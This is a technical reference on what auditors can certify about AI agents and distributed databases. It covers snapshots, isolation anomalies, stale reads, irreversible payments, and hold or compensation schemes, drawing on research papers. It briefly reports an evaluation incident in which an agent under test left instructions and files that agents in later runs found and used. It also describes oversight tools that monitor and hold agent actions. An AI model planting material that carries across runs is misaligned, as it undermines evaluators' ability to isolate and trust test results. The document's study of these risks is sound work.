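Some claims are about the order of events, not about any state. Suppose the company requires a manager to approve a £120 refund before the agent pays it. If they follow the rule, the final state contains an approval and a payment, but it may be identical if the agent pays first and the manager approves afterwards to tidy up the file. "Approval preceded payment" is a trace property, and an auditor who has only the final state can't check it.

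A snapshot can still show that the agent broke the rule. If a consistent snapshot contains the payment but no approval, and the system never deletes approvals, then no approval can have led to the payment. A snapshot that contains both doesn't establish their order. Two snapshots can, if the auditor finishes one that contains the approval before starting another that lacks the payment. The payment had not happened when the second snapshot started, and by then the approval was already recorded in the first.

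Even if the approval came before the payment, the agent may not have known about it. The manager might enter the approval in the approvals database at 10:10, and the agent might pay at 10:20 without ever checking that database. To check that the agent paid because of the approval, the auditor needs a chain of events in the log from the approval to the payment, such as a database query and its reply. Even this chain shows only that the approval could have affected the payment, not that it did.

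The company can make the order visible in a snapshot by storing more history in the state. The payment tool could check for an approval each time it runs and set a permanent flag if it pays without one. "The agent has made an unapproved payment" would then be a stable property that an auditor could check like the leaked bank details. To detect conflicting uses of shared data, Cooper and Marzullo similarly suggest that each process add the data it has read and written to its recorded state. They consider conditions on histories more powerful than conditions on states, but also more complex to use. However, somebody has to choose the extra fields before the events happen.

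Neither snapshots nor a log can refute a claim that something will happen eventually, with no time limit. If the company claims that the agent eventually answers every customer, an unanswered email from January doesn't disprove it, because the agent could still answer next year. The auditor can test the claim only if it has a deadline, such as two working days.

### Does a commitment happen at an instant?

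In *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure*, Paul Borrill argues that some claims that seem to be about a system's state are really about its history. His main example is a checkpoint of an AI training run, in which thousands of components must all save their state for the same round of training. Borrill says it is a category mistake to speak of the time at which everything was saved, because a saved checkpoint results from a procedure that takes time and can fail partway through. He concludes that "all components have committed" is a trace property, meaning that it depends on the history of events and not on the system's state at any instant.

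If the argument were right, it would matter to the company, because a transfer between accounts X and Y should also take effect in both databases or in neither. But Borrill's own definition counts against the argument, because it requires a commitment to be stable, so that no failure the model allows can undo it in any component. If each component also keeps a durable record of its commitment, as his model supposes, then "all components have committed" is a stable property of the global state. An auditor who finds it true in a consistent snapshot can conclude that it was true when recording ended.

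Borrill's proof is that a component reaches the committed state only after a particular sequence of events, but the same is true of any state that takes work to reach, including a bank balance. A better test of a trace property is whether it can hold for one history and not for another that ends in the same state. "Approval preceded payment" meets this test, but "both databases have committed" doesn't if each database records its commitment.

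He also proves that no clock time fixed in advance can mark the boundary of a commitment. Suppose the company announces that a transfer will take effect in both databases at noon. Y's database may be slow and still be writing the change at noon, when X's has already saved it. If Y's database then crashes, one account has the new balance and the other has the old one. The same thing can happen at any other time the company chooses.

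This is a sound reason to distrust a checkpoint labelled "complete at 12:00" if only the clock supports the label. But a particular run may still have an instant when both databases are committed. If both commit and neither reverts, they are both committed from the moment the later one commits. The company can't choose that moment in advance, and there may be no component that can identify it when it happens.

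Borrill's remedy also works well with consistent cuts. Each component saves its state provisionally and reports to a coordinator. If every component reports in time, the coordinator decides to commit and tells them all. Otherwise it tells them to discard the new state. Borrill calls the decision to commit the commit point, and describes it as an event in the procedure instead of a reading on a clock. A consistent cut that contains this decision must also contain every provisional save, because the saves caused it. An auditor who finds the decision in a snapshot therefore knows that every component had saved its state.

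The same snapshot might show that X has received the decision while the message to Y is still in transit. The snapshot is consistent, but Y has not yet marked the transfer as committed. Borrill is right that all-or-nothing commitment requires more than causal consistency, so an auditor shouldn't take a consistent snapshot as proof that every transaction in it is complete. Whether Y can still fail to follow the decision depends on outcome finality, which means that no later event can change the reported result.

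Borrill's estimate of how often checkpoints are incomplete is less convincing. If 4,000 units each have an independent 99.99% chance of saving successfully, all of them succeed in about 67% of attempts. Failures that tend to occur together would usually raise that percentage, although Borrill says they would make the result worse. In the extreme case where all the units succeed or fail together, they all succeed 99.99% of the time.

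### What each kind of record allows

The table gives the strongest conclusions an auditor can draw if every snapshot is consistent, each snapshot starts after the previous one is complete, and the log is accurate and has no gaps. Missing records weaken all of these conclusions.

| Question | One snapshot | Repeated snapshots | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agent sent out a customer's data? | If found, yes, by the end of recording. If not found, not before recording began | Also the period in which the agent sent it | Which step sent it, and what could have influenced that step |
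| Is the permission open? | Whether it was open when its component recorded its state | The same for each recording, but openings in between need a counter | Every period in which it was open, up to the end of the log |
| Was the file readable while the permission was open? | Possibly, if the snapshot shows both. Otherwise no conclusion | Definitely, if a counter shows the permission stayed open around a snapshot with a readable file | Possibly, definitely or impossible |
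| Did a manager approve the refund before the agent paid it? | If the payment is there without an approval, no approval led to it. If both are there, no conclusion | Yes, if one snapshot contains the approval and a later one still lacks the payment | Whether a chain of events links the approval to the payment |
| Have both databases committed the transfer? | If found, yes, by the end of recording, provided neither can revert | Also the period in which the later one committed | Which event decided the commitment, and which steps led to it |
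| Do the accounts always add up? | A wrong total shows that they can fail to. A right total covers only the recorded state | The same for more states | Whether they added up in every state that the recorded events allow, but not in future runs |

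## What goes wrong when agents and users change the same data at once?

Suppose the company moves accounts X and Y into one database, with £100 in each. The refund agent then transfers £30 from Y to X in two writes, and an auditor's program reads both balances between the two writes. It finds £100 in X and £70 in Y. The £30 is missing because the second write hasn't happened yet, and there is no message in transit to account for it. Databases prevent this by treating the two writes as one transaction. Other programs can't read either change until the transaction commits, which is when the database makes both changes permanent together.

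The auditor's program must also read the data in a transaction. If it reads X and Y in separate requests, a transfer made between those requests can still distort the total, as in the earlier examples. When both reads are in one transaction, the database can return values that are consistent with each other. How consistent they are depends on the isolation level, a setting that controls how much transactions running at the same time can affect one another.

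Serializability is the strictest of the common isolation levels. Transactions are serializable if everything they read and the final data could have come from running them one at a time in some order. If every transaction, run alone, keeps a rule such as "transfers leave the total unchanged", a serializable report will never show that rule broken.

Snapshot isolation is weaker and very common. *Analysing Snapshot Isolation* defines it by two rules. Each transaction reads the data as they stood when it started. It can commit only if, since it started, no other transaction has committed a change to an item that it also changed. Otherwise it aborts, so the database discards its changes and the program has to try again.

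The second rule covers only writes, so two transactions can each change data the other has read. This problem is called write skew. In the standard example, a refund agent and a purchasing agent may each pay out £100 only if accounts X and Y together hold more than £100. Both agents check at the same moment and find a total of £200. The refund agent then pays £100 from X, and the purchasing agent pays £100 from Y. Because they changed different accounts, both transactions commit, leaving both accounts empty. If the transactions had run one after the other, the second agent would have found exactly £100 and stopped.

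The equation from the start of this reference doesn't reveal the fault, since two empty accounts and £200 in payments still add up to £200. An auditor therefore needs to know which isolation level the company uses, and shouldn't assume it is the strictest. *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable*, by Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues, reports that no major database product at the time guaranteed serializability by default. Snapshot isolation doesn't always cause errors, however. The paper notes that TPC-C, a widely used benchmark application, runs under it without any.

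### A checkpoint with no transaction in progress

By April 1980, Nancy Griffeth, Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch were working on the auditor's side of this problem. They wanted to audit assets spread over several computers without delaying transactions or obtaining a balance that could never have existed. A progress report from that month, filed with Georgia Tech's *Theory of Systems of Asynchronous Parallel Processors*, lists their project on audit algorithms.

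*Global States of a Distributed System* (Fischer, Griffeth and Lynch, 1982) calls a global state consistent if no transactions are in progress. It defines a global checkpoint as a transaction that must see a consistent state to work correctly, and gives an algorithm for adding these checkpoints to any distributed transaction system without interfering with its ordinary transactions.

Fischer and colleagues' definition is stricter than a consistent cut. Suppose accounts X and Y are in separate databases, each starts with £100, and £30 is on its way from Y to X. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm can record £100 in X, £70 in Y and £30 in transit. Under Fischer and colleagues' definition, the auditor must see either £100 in each account or £130 in X and £70 in Y.

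A busy system may never have a moment with no transaction in progress, so a checkpoint may have to assemble a state that the system never passed through. For transfers of fixed sums, one simple way would be to label every transaction as old if it began before the checkpoint and new if it began afterwards. Both kinds run normally, without waiting, but each database keeps a second balance for every account that includes only the old transactions. When the last old transaction has finished, the second balances show a state in which every transfer is complete.

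Labels are not enough when a transaction's outcome depends on what it reads. Suppose account X holds £100, a new payment empties it, and an old payment of £50 then fails for lack of money. The extra figure leaves out the new payment, so the auditor sees £100 in the account and a £50 payment refused for no apparent reason. To avoid this, a checkpoint has to account for what each transaction read as well as what it wrote.

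### A correct report that fits no order of events

Fekete, O'Neil and O'Neil (2004) showed in *A Read-Only Transaction Anomaly Under Snapshot Isolation* that a transaction that only reads data can be unsafe under snapshot isolation. Database researchers had long assumed that such transactions were safe. According to a passage quoted in a Stack Exchange discussion, *read only transaction anomaly*, this had seemed self-evident because all the reads take place at one instant.

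In their example, a customer has a current account and a savings account, both empty. The bank charges £1 if a withdrawal takes the combined balance below zero. Three transactions overlap:

1. A withdrawal of £10 from the current account begins, and reads a balance of zero in both accounts.
2. A deposit adds £20 to the savings account and commits.
3. A report reads £0 in the current account and £20 in savings.
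4. The withdrawal, still using the balances it read at the start, takes out the £10, adds the £1 charge and commits.

The deposit and the withdrawal change different accounts, so snapshot isolation lets both commit. The table compares the result with the results of running the transactions one at a time, in each of the six possible orders.

| Order | Report shows (current, savings) | Final balances (current, savings) |
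|---|---|---|
| Report, withdrawal, deposit | £0, £20 not yet paid in (£0) | −£11, £20 |
| Withdrawal, report, deposit | −£11, £0 | −£11, £20 |
| Withdrawal, deposit, report | −£11, £20 | −£11, £20 |
| Report, deposit, withdrawal | £0, £0 | −£10, £20 |
| Deposit, report, withdrawal | £0, £20 | −£10, £20 |
| Deposit, withdrawal, report | −£10, £20 | −£10, £20 |
| **What happened** | **£0, £20** | **−£11, £20** |

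No order of the transactions produces both the report and the final balances. The charge makes sense only if the withdrawal came before the deposit, but the report shows the deposit without the withdrawal. Without the report there would be no contradiction, because a withdrawal followed by a deposit explains the final balances.

The person who started the Stack Exchange discussion asked why this counts as an anomaly, since the report correctly shows the data committed at the time. It becomes a problem when an auditor uses the report to judge a later event. An auditor who saw £20 in savings before the withdrawal went through would conclude that the bank had charged the customer wrongly. But the withdrawal program correctly applied its rule to the balances it had read. The auditor can certify that the accounts held £0 and £20 when the report ran, but not that the withdrawal program read those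 balances.

The report also fails Fischer and colleagues' test, because the withdrawal was in progress when the report read the accounts. This anomaly can't occur if the database takes the report's snapshot while no updating transaction is in progress, because every update has then either committed already or will start later and see all the earlier ones. But an auditor could wait a long time for such a moment.

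*Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008) changes the database's own method of controlling concurrent transactions to prevent these anomalies. Previously, developers had to analyse the conflicts between every pair of transactions, then add artificial locks or conflicting writes to their programs. Either remedy has to cover the deposit and the withdrawal, so an auditor who chooses a stricter setting for the report alone may gain nothing.

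### Copying a live database in pieces

Reading an entire large table in one transaction can take a long time. DBLog, a method that Netflix introduced in 2019, instead copies the table in pieces while other programs keep changing it. The open-source projects Debezium and Apache Flink CDC now use versions of it. *A Theoretical Study of DBLog* (Andreakis, 2026) proves when the assembled copy is equivalent to a snapshot.

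DBLog uses the database's log, which lists committed changes in order. It writes a marker to the log before and after it reads each piece of the table. If the log shows a change to a row between the two markers, DBLog discards the copy of that row it read, because the log contains a value at least as recent. It adds the remaining rows to the stream of logged changes.

In Andreakis's example, Alice has $50, Bob has $100, and Carol hasn't opened an account yet. DBLog reads Alice's and Bob's rows together and Carol's row later.

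| Log position | Change in the database | What DBLog reads just afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's balance falls to $30 | Alice $30, Bob $100 |
| 2 | Carol opens an account with $25 | |
| 3 | Bob's balance rises to $120 | Carol $25 |
| 4 | Carol's balance rises to $35 | |

To rebuild the table, a program goes through the changes and readings in order and keeps the latest value for each account. The result is $30 for Alice, $120 for Bob and $35 for Carol, which is what the database held after the fourth change. It matches even though DBLog never read all three balances together and its readings for Bob and Carol were out of date by the end. Andreakis calls the result a virtual cut. If Bob then closes his account, adding that log entry moves the cut forward without DBLog having to read the table again.

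A virtual cut can come with a certificate, from which an independent program can check the result against the recorded log entries, markers and readings. Andreakis used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify every theorem. The guarantee has conditions:

- The log lists changes in a definite order and keeps each one until DBLog has captured it.
- The markers show where in that order each reading belongs.
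- All the rows in one piece reflect the same log position.

The operator has to ensure these conditions hold. The checking program can confirm that the evidence is consistent, but not that DBLog's readings match what was in the database. The proof also doesn't cover the system that receives the copy, which might apply the changes in the wrong order.

This gives an auditor a practical way to get a precise statement about one database, such as "these were the balances at log position 4", but the statement is no stronger than an ordinary snapshot. If the bank in the overdraft example ran DBLog and ended the copy just after the deposit, the certificate would be valid and the copy would show £0 and £20. The log of changes also doesn't record what each transaction read, which the auditor needs to explain the £1 charge.

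### Agents that think between reading and writing

An agent may read a record, spend minutes reasoning or waiting for a manager, and then act. Holding a database transaction open that long is rarely practical, so the agent reads in one transaction and writes in another. Even a serializable database, which makes transactions behave as if they ran one at a time, doesn't stop the data from changing between those two transactions, so the agent may act on outdated data.

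*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that books flights. The agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to write the booking request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th, so the customer has the wrong ticket even though no component has failed.

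Khan calls this stale generation and lists it with four other anomalies. Four of the five fall on a scale of protection levels, where each level also prevents everything the lower levels prevent.

| Anomaly | Example | Lowest level that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | The refund limit changes while the agent is writing, and the agent acts on the old limit | 1 |
| Causal cascade | The purchasing agent acts on a plan that another agent then withdraws | 2 |
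| Tool-effect reordering | Two tool calls take effect in the wrong order | 3 |
| Phantom tool | The agent chooses a tool that the company removes before the call | 4 |
| Split view | Two agents read different copies of the same record | Not on the scale |

Khan used a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of steps in a small system, and found an example of each of the four anomalies on the scale with two agents and at most four operations. Khan also shows that a consistent snapshot doesn't prevent stale generation. The flight agent could have read every detail of the trip from one consistent snapshot and still booked the wrong date. The system also has to ensure that the values an agent has read don't change before it writes. Khan acknowledges that write skew exposes the same gap in databases. With agents, however, a conflict discards a model's reasoning instead of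 a quick database update.

Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of cases in the pilot's three workloads. Khan designed the workloads behind the lowest and highest figures to produce extreme results, so those two figures don't indicate how common the problem is in real companies. In a separate test with models from three families, supervisors withdrew a plan in 120 sessions, and Khan's level 2 software prevented other agents from acting on it every time. The protections for levels 3 and 4 have been tried only in artificial schedules, without live models.

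One version of the software skipped its check when an agent's operation wrote nothing, so 3% of the stale reads or sessions affected by them went undetected in one workload. Skipping the check is similar to the old assumption about read-only reports. An agent that reads an outdated refund limit and quotes it to a customer misleads the customer without changing any data.

Khan found no records of stale generation in production, and the flight booking is an invented example. The evidence is better for a simpler fault, the lost update, in which two programs read the same value and the second to write erases the first one's change. Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test. Khan also made tool effects occur in the wrong order with LangGraph, the agent framework described earlier.

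The proofs that Khan's detectors work assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but real models don't. An agent that acted on an outdated value might also have made the same choice with the new one. A detector can therefore show that an agent acted on an outdated value, but not that the outdated value changed what it did.

### Which changes matter

Many changes make no difference to what an agent is about to do. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, distinguish a version conflict, where something the agent read has changed, from a decision conflict, where the change removes the justification for the agent's action. In their example, a refund agent proposes to refund £80 for a defective item under a limit of £100, and waits for approval. Any of these changes could happen before it pays:

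| Change | Effect on the refund | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None, apart from the name shown | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | £80 is still allowed | Continue |
| A correction shows that the item isn't defective | The reason for this refund has gone | Plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | The agent no longer has authority | Block |
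| Another worker pays the refund | The payment would be a duplicate | Block |

A conventional version check would treat all five alike. Lyu and colleagues' system, ATR, stores the values the agent read and the conditions that must remain true for its action to be justified. The developer writes these conditions as code, so ATR doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its own reasoning. Just before the agent acts, ATR compares the current versions with the stored ones and, if anything has changed, rechecks the conditions the change could affect.

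The refund limit could still change between ATR's check and the payment. ATR therefore sends the version it checked along with the request, and the database makes the change only if that version is still current. This protects only what the database can check. If the refund limit is in a separate policy system, it can change without changing the order's version, and the payment will still go through.

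Lyu and colleagues ran 210,000 simulated executions. In 126,000 of them (60%), a change should have stopped the action. With no check, all of these actions went ahead. A rule that made the agent plan again after any change stopped them all, but also interrupted the 84,000 actions that were still justified. ATR gave the right response every time. This confirms little more than that the program applies its rules correctly, because the executions repeated just 15 different cases, no language model took part, and the same rules defined both the conditions and the right answers. In a real company, listing every condition that matters would be harder than applying the rules.

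Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an example of an error that a missing condition can cause. A cost agent gets a price for a steel beam, and a design agent then lengthens the beam. An order at the old price may still be within the budget and the agent's authority, so checks on the current state can all pass. To catch the error, the harness has to record which version of the beam the price was for. Heng concludes that before an action takes effect, the harness must recheck everything the agent read.

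An agent's work can also be undone after it has finished. In Heng's tests on simulated telephone support, another process silently reversed a change the agent had made. Agents scored 0.07 out of 1 when their actions were checked against policy only at the time of each call, because they treated the job as done. When a harness detected the reversal and notified them, they repeated the change in all 15 episodes and scored 1.00.

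Giving agents fresher data does not always keep them within a shared limit. Heng had teams of three agents share a limit of 20 command runs. The teams exceeded it in all five trials, and in four out of five when they could see the current count. When the harness kept the count and blocked the 21st run, no team exceeded the limit. Five trials are very few, but the result is what one would expect from write skew, where each agent can read an accurate total and make a permitted choice, yet together they break the limit.

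### What an auditor can certify, and what it costs

The table applies when all the data are in one database and the auditor reads them as described. If the data are in separate databases, the auditor also needs a way to coordinate the reads.

| Protection | What the auditor can certify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reads of committed data | Each value was in the database when the program read it | Whether the values were ever there together |
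| Snapshot isolation | All the values were there together at one moment | Whether agents kept rules that involve several records, and whether one order explains both the report and later events |
| Serializability, including the auditor's report | The report and all the transactions fit one order | Whether that order matches the clock, and whether agents acted on values from earlier transactions |
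| A check that everything the agent read is unchanged when it writes | The agent did not act on an outdated value | Whether its decision was right |
| A check of the conditions for an action, tied to the write | The conditions that the database checked were true when the action took effect | Conditions that nobody listed or that depend on other systems |

The last two rows are about the agents' conduct, which an auditor can't establish by reading the balances. The harness has to run the checks while the agent works and record them. ATR, for example, adds an entry for each check, identifying the evidence and the version of the rule.

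Locking is the simplest way to keep data unchanged while an agent thinks, but it makes other agents wait. If the refund agent locks account X for two minutes while it considers each refund, the company can pay at most 30 refunds an hour from that account, and the purchasing agent can't use it in the meantime. In Khan's pilot, locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

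The alternative is to let agents work without locks and check for conflicts when they write. Khan found that this used about 8% more tokens in one workload and made no measurable difference in the others. Checks are fast. ATR typically took about 11 microseconds, not counting database and network access. Most of the extra work comes from failed checks, which force the agent to start again. If something relevant changes during half of all attempts, the agent will need two attempts on average, each with its own model calls. A slow agent working on records that change often may rarely finish, so locking may be the better choice there.

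Rechecking only the conditions that matter avoids many of these restarts, but a company that omits a necessary condition may let through a payment it should have stopped. For irreversible actions, Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking the action whenever the system that carries it out can't check a necessary condition when it acts. This would often apply to a refund agent that relies on an outside payment provider.

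## What can be concluded when actions are unfinished or cannot be undone?

Suppose the refund agent asks the payment provider to pay a customer £120, and the provider replies that it has accepted the request. An auditor who looks a minute later can't report that the customer has the money, because the payment may still fail. It may also succeed while the auditor is still writing the verdict. The company can't take the money back after that, so if the auditor finds that the refund broke a rule, it is too late to prevent it.

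### When a result is final

Researchers usually score an agent's task as soon as the agent stops. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) points out that a tool call may still be running then, so the result can change after scoring. Such a score lacks outcome finality, which depends on the period and the part of the system that the claim covers.

What auditors can conclude depends largely on how they word the claim. If a provider has accepted a refund but the payment is still pending at noon, an auditor can give a final verdict on "the provider accepted the refund by noon", but not on "the provider paid it within 24 hours" or "the provider will eventually pay it". An auditor can also give a final verdict on finding that a stable property holds, because such a property stays true once it becomes true. If the property doesn't hold yet, the result could change as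 long as an unfinished operation could still make it true.

Under Casheekar and Tangirala's rule, an auditor gives a final verdict only after dealing with every effect that could change the result. The auditor can block the effect, follow it until its outcome is known, or show that every possible outcome leads to the same verdict. Until the auditor has done one of these for every such effect, the result is unresolved.

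Suppose the claim is that refunds requested before noon will cost no more than £200. At noon the provider has paid £60, and a request for £120 is pending. The total will be either £60 or £180, so the claim is true as long as the provider can't pay the same request twice. If the limit were £150, the auditor would have to report the result as unresolved.

Casheekar and Tangirala ask separately whether one run, meaning one attempt at a task, can affect another. They cite an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent under test left behind instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used. Evaluators shouldn't count runs that can affect one another as independent trials. They can account for the connection in the analysis or count the connected runs as one unit.

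When an auditor samples real cases, several failures can share one cause. Suppose 31 of 200 sampled refunds lacked a manager's approval. If the agent saved a mistaken note during one case and relied on it in the other 30, all 31 failures come from a single mistake, and they are poor evidence of how often the agent makes new ones.

### An experiment with delayed writes

Casheekar and Tangirala tested both problems by replaying a fixed list of tool calls, without a model. One call asked a service on the same computer to change a stored value. The service acknowledged the request and made the change after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They ran 50 trials at each delay and scored them in three ways:

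| When they scored the trial | Successes out of 200 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the tool calls ended | 50 | Only the changes with no delay were complete |
| After waiting for the change to finish | 200 | Every change eventually succeeded |
| After cancelling any pending change and confirming the cancellation | 50 | The other 150 changes never happened |

Scoring immediately and cancelling unfinished work gave the same score for different reasons. Immediate scoring missed 150 changes that were about to succeed, while cancelling prevented them. An auditor who cancels unfinished work to get a definite result may therefore cause the failure that the audit reports.

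In a second test, run A requested a change, and run B then set its own starting value in the same service. Run B counted as a success if its value was still there at scoring. A's change overwrote B's value in all 150 pairs where the change was delayed. In the other 50 pairs, A's change finished before B set its value, so it didn't overwrite it.

Run A never affected run B when the two runs stored their values under different names, or when the researchers waited for A's change to finish, reset the service and checked the reset before starting B. Resetting before A's change finished wouldn't work, because the change could arrive afterwards. Waiting without a reset would settle A's result but leave its value in the service, where B could find it.

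Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays and set up the shared service themselves, so the experiment shows how these errors arise but not how often. They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent evaluations, including SWE-bench, a collection of coding tasks. Eight fully documented how they reset or deliberately kept their state. None fully documented what happens to unfinished operations before scoring. Six didn't mention it, two covered it in part, and it didn't apply to the other two because their tools finish their work before they return. Only three gave full evidence for counting runs separately. One person classified all the documentation, the ten evaluations weren't a random sample, and their operators may have unpublished safeguards.

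### A record of what is still open

An ordinary log may show that the agent requested a payment without showing what became of it. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record, with an entry for each operation or resource that could still change the result or reach another run. An entry for the refund might look like this at 10:30:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Refund 1042 |
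| What started it | Payment call at 10:02, for £120 |
| Resource and who controls it | A payment, controlled by the provider |
| Handle for looking it up | The provider's payment reference |
| Status | Pending |
| Possible later states | Paid, failed or cancelled |
| Other runs it could affect | Any that use account X, including the purchasing agent's |
| Latest check | The provider's answer at 10:30 |
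| Treatment in the audit | Unresolved |

The handle matters most, because it lets the auditor ask the provider directly instead of relying on the agent's report. The last field records only the auditor's decision, so marking the payment unresolved or setting a limit on its cost doesn't stop it from going through. The software around each tool can fill in most of the record, and the agent can report further effects. But an empty record doesn't prove that nothing is unfinished, since the software may have failed to detect an effect.

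### Outputs that a system cannot take back

Designers of crash-recovery methods also had to deal with irreversible actions. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't retrieve the money it has dispensed. A system that restarts from an earlier state may have no record of having printed or paid anything. So before it sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, which the survey traces to 1985 work by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini.

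Suppose the refund agent's model writes a call to pay £120. The harness sends the request to the payment provider but crashes before saving the model's reply. It restarts from a point before the model's decision and asks the model again. This time the model refuses the refund, so the company's log shows a refusal but the provider's records show a payment.

In Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, components inside the system exchange messages without waiting for storage, and each message carries a list of the earlier messages it depends on. A message to the outside world has to wait until the system has saved everything that caused it. If the harness follows this rule, an auditor can trace every payment request back to the model's reply and the inputs behind it, even after a crash. The rule slightly delays every outgoing action, and it doesn't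 ensure that a payment is correct.

The patent treats even an acknowledgement as output, because the sender may rely on it. It suggests an early acknowledgement that means only that the message has arrived, and a later one that means the sender no longer has to be ready to resend it. A provider's "accepted" response could mean either, so an auditor should find out which before relying on it.

### Why restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

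Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint does not undo its actions in outside services, so it may pay the same refund twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. In ten trials, the agent made a transfer, went back to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and continued. The bank made a duplicate transfer in all ten, and in none of ten other trials without a restore.

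The bank did use a common protection against duplicates, the single-use request identifier. The sender attaches a unique code to each request, and the receiver doesn't act again on a code it has already seen. This works if a program repeats its request exactly. But after a restore, the model may write the request again with a new code, and the bank will treat it as a new transfer.

The experiment was small, but the problem is probably widespread. Zheng and colleagues surveyed twelve agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. In the tests by Wu, Li and colleagues described earlier, recovery also repeated or skipped nearly all the interrupted actions.

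The harness can avoid duplicates of this kind by creating the code itself, for example from the refund's case number, and storing it where a restore can't change it. An auditor can then claim that the provider paid refund 1042 at most once, if the provider keeps a record of the code for as long as the harness might retry. The claim doesn't cover a second refund that the agent opens for the same complaint under a new case number.

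Zheng and colleagues propose another protection, also called ACRFence, which would log irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the logged ones. If the new call meant the same thing as a logged call, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without repeating the action. If it differed, for instance by naming another recipient, ACRFence would block it until the operator explicitly started a new branch of work. The researchers haven't built ACRFence yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

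### Holding an action until it has been checked

A company can also hold each irreversible action until a person or a program has checked it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole task at a time. Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a private copy and puts outgoing actions, such as messages and payments, in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each action drew on. It then checks everything together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the current policy. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the approved actions; otherwise, it discards both.

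Like OpenAI's monitor of whole action sequences, this can catch a harmful combination of routine steps. In one example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. The message may reveal the key to people who shouldn't have it.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows with risks of this sort. An ordinary agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing tools blocked the action in 14 workflows and detected it too late in another five, while Cordon blocked it in all 45. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, which makes the perfect score less impressive. On two standard sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

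While the refund is in the outbox, an auditor can state that the agent hasn't paid it and that the company can still stop it. Once the request has reached the provider, either statement may be false. Both also hold only if every payment must go through the outbox. Cordon blocks tools whose effects it can't observe, or records that they are outside its control. After a crash, it doesn't resend an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

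*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent carry out reversible actions immediately but holds back irreversible ones. In one test, it held back all 500 emails that the agent should not have sent and released all 500 valid ones. This protection depends on developers classifying each action correctly. Also, if a task includes several irreversible actions, one may succeed before another fails. For example, a payment may go through before the email provider rejects the confirmation.

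When Atomix abandons a task, it gives each effect a label that an auditor can use. "Clean" means Atomix reversed the effect, "leaked" means an irreversible action had already gone out, and "unresolved" covers cases such as a failed reversal.

### What holding costs

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds when Cordon asked for approvals and received them all. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks with Cordon took about a quarter less time than tasks with the ordinary agent, which made more model calls. The wait must have added about 12 seconds per task. If a manager took an hour to respond, the wait would far exceed the time saved.

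Holding an action also pauses any of the agent's work that depends on the result. When Atomix holds a call, the agent receives only a notice that the call is queued. The refund agent can move on to another case, but it can't tell the customer that the provider has paid or give them the payment reference. If its next step depends on the provider's answer, it has to wait, much as it would if the auditor had stopped it.

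The company can limit the disruption by holding only the actions that need checking. In *MemTX* (2026), a system for managing agents' memory, a refund call stays blocked until the agent confirms or withdraws its stored conclusion that the customer is eligible. Other work can continue. The delay is reasonable for a large refund that can wait until the afternoon, but less reasonable for a payment to a supplier whose quotation expires in five minutes.

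### Correcting an action afterwards

If holding an action would take too long, the company can let it go ahead and correct it later if necessary. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to do this by dividing a long transaction into a series of shorter steps, called a saga, and pairing each step with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for those already complete.

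Suppose a company processes a refund by setting aside £120 in account X, marking the order as refunded and emailing the customer, all before the provider makes the payment. If the payment fails, the company sends a correction, removes the mark and releases the £120. But the first email remains in the customer's inbox, and the customer may already have spent money because of it.

Other programs can also see each step before the saga is complete. The purchasing agent may turn down a supplier's offer because account X has too little money, and releasing the £120 later won't bring the offer back. A consistent snapshot taken halfway through a saga can show an order as refunded even though the provider never pays the refund. An auditor therefore needs to know which sagas are unfinished and which corrections are outstanding.

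*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) allows compensation to range from a plain undo to a step designed for one application. An auditor may be able to confirm that a plain undo of an internal transfer restored the correct balances, but after an apology to a customer, the auditor can say only that the company sent a correction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets a higher standard by requiring that rollback or compensation leave no invalid side effects, which no company could promise for an email the recipient has read.

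Compensation is riskier if a model has to work out the steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that SagaLLM, an agent system based on sagas, relies on a model to choose the compensating action and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. For example, if the refund agent has paid a supplier twice, it might ask for the wrong amount back. *POLAR* (2026) adds that in SagaLLM and similar systems, an auditor can examine the rollback only after it has run. For payments, it would be safer for developers to write the compensating steps in advance, so that an auditor can check them before they are used.

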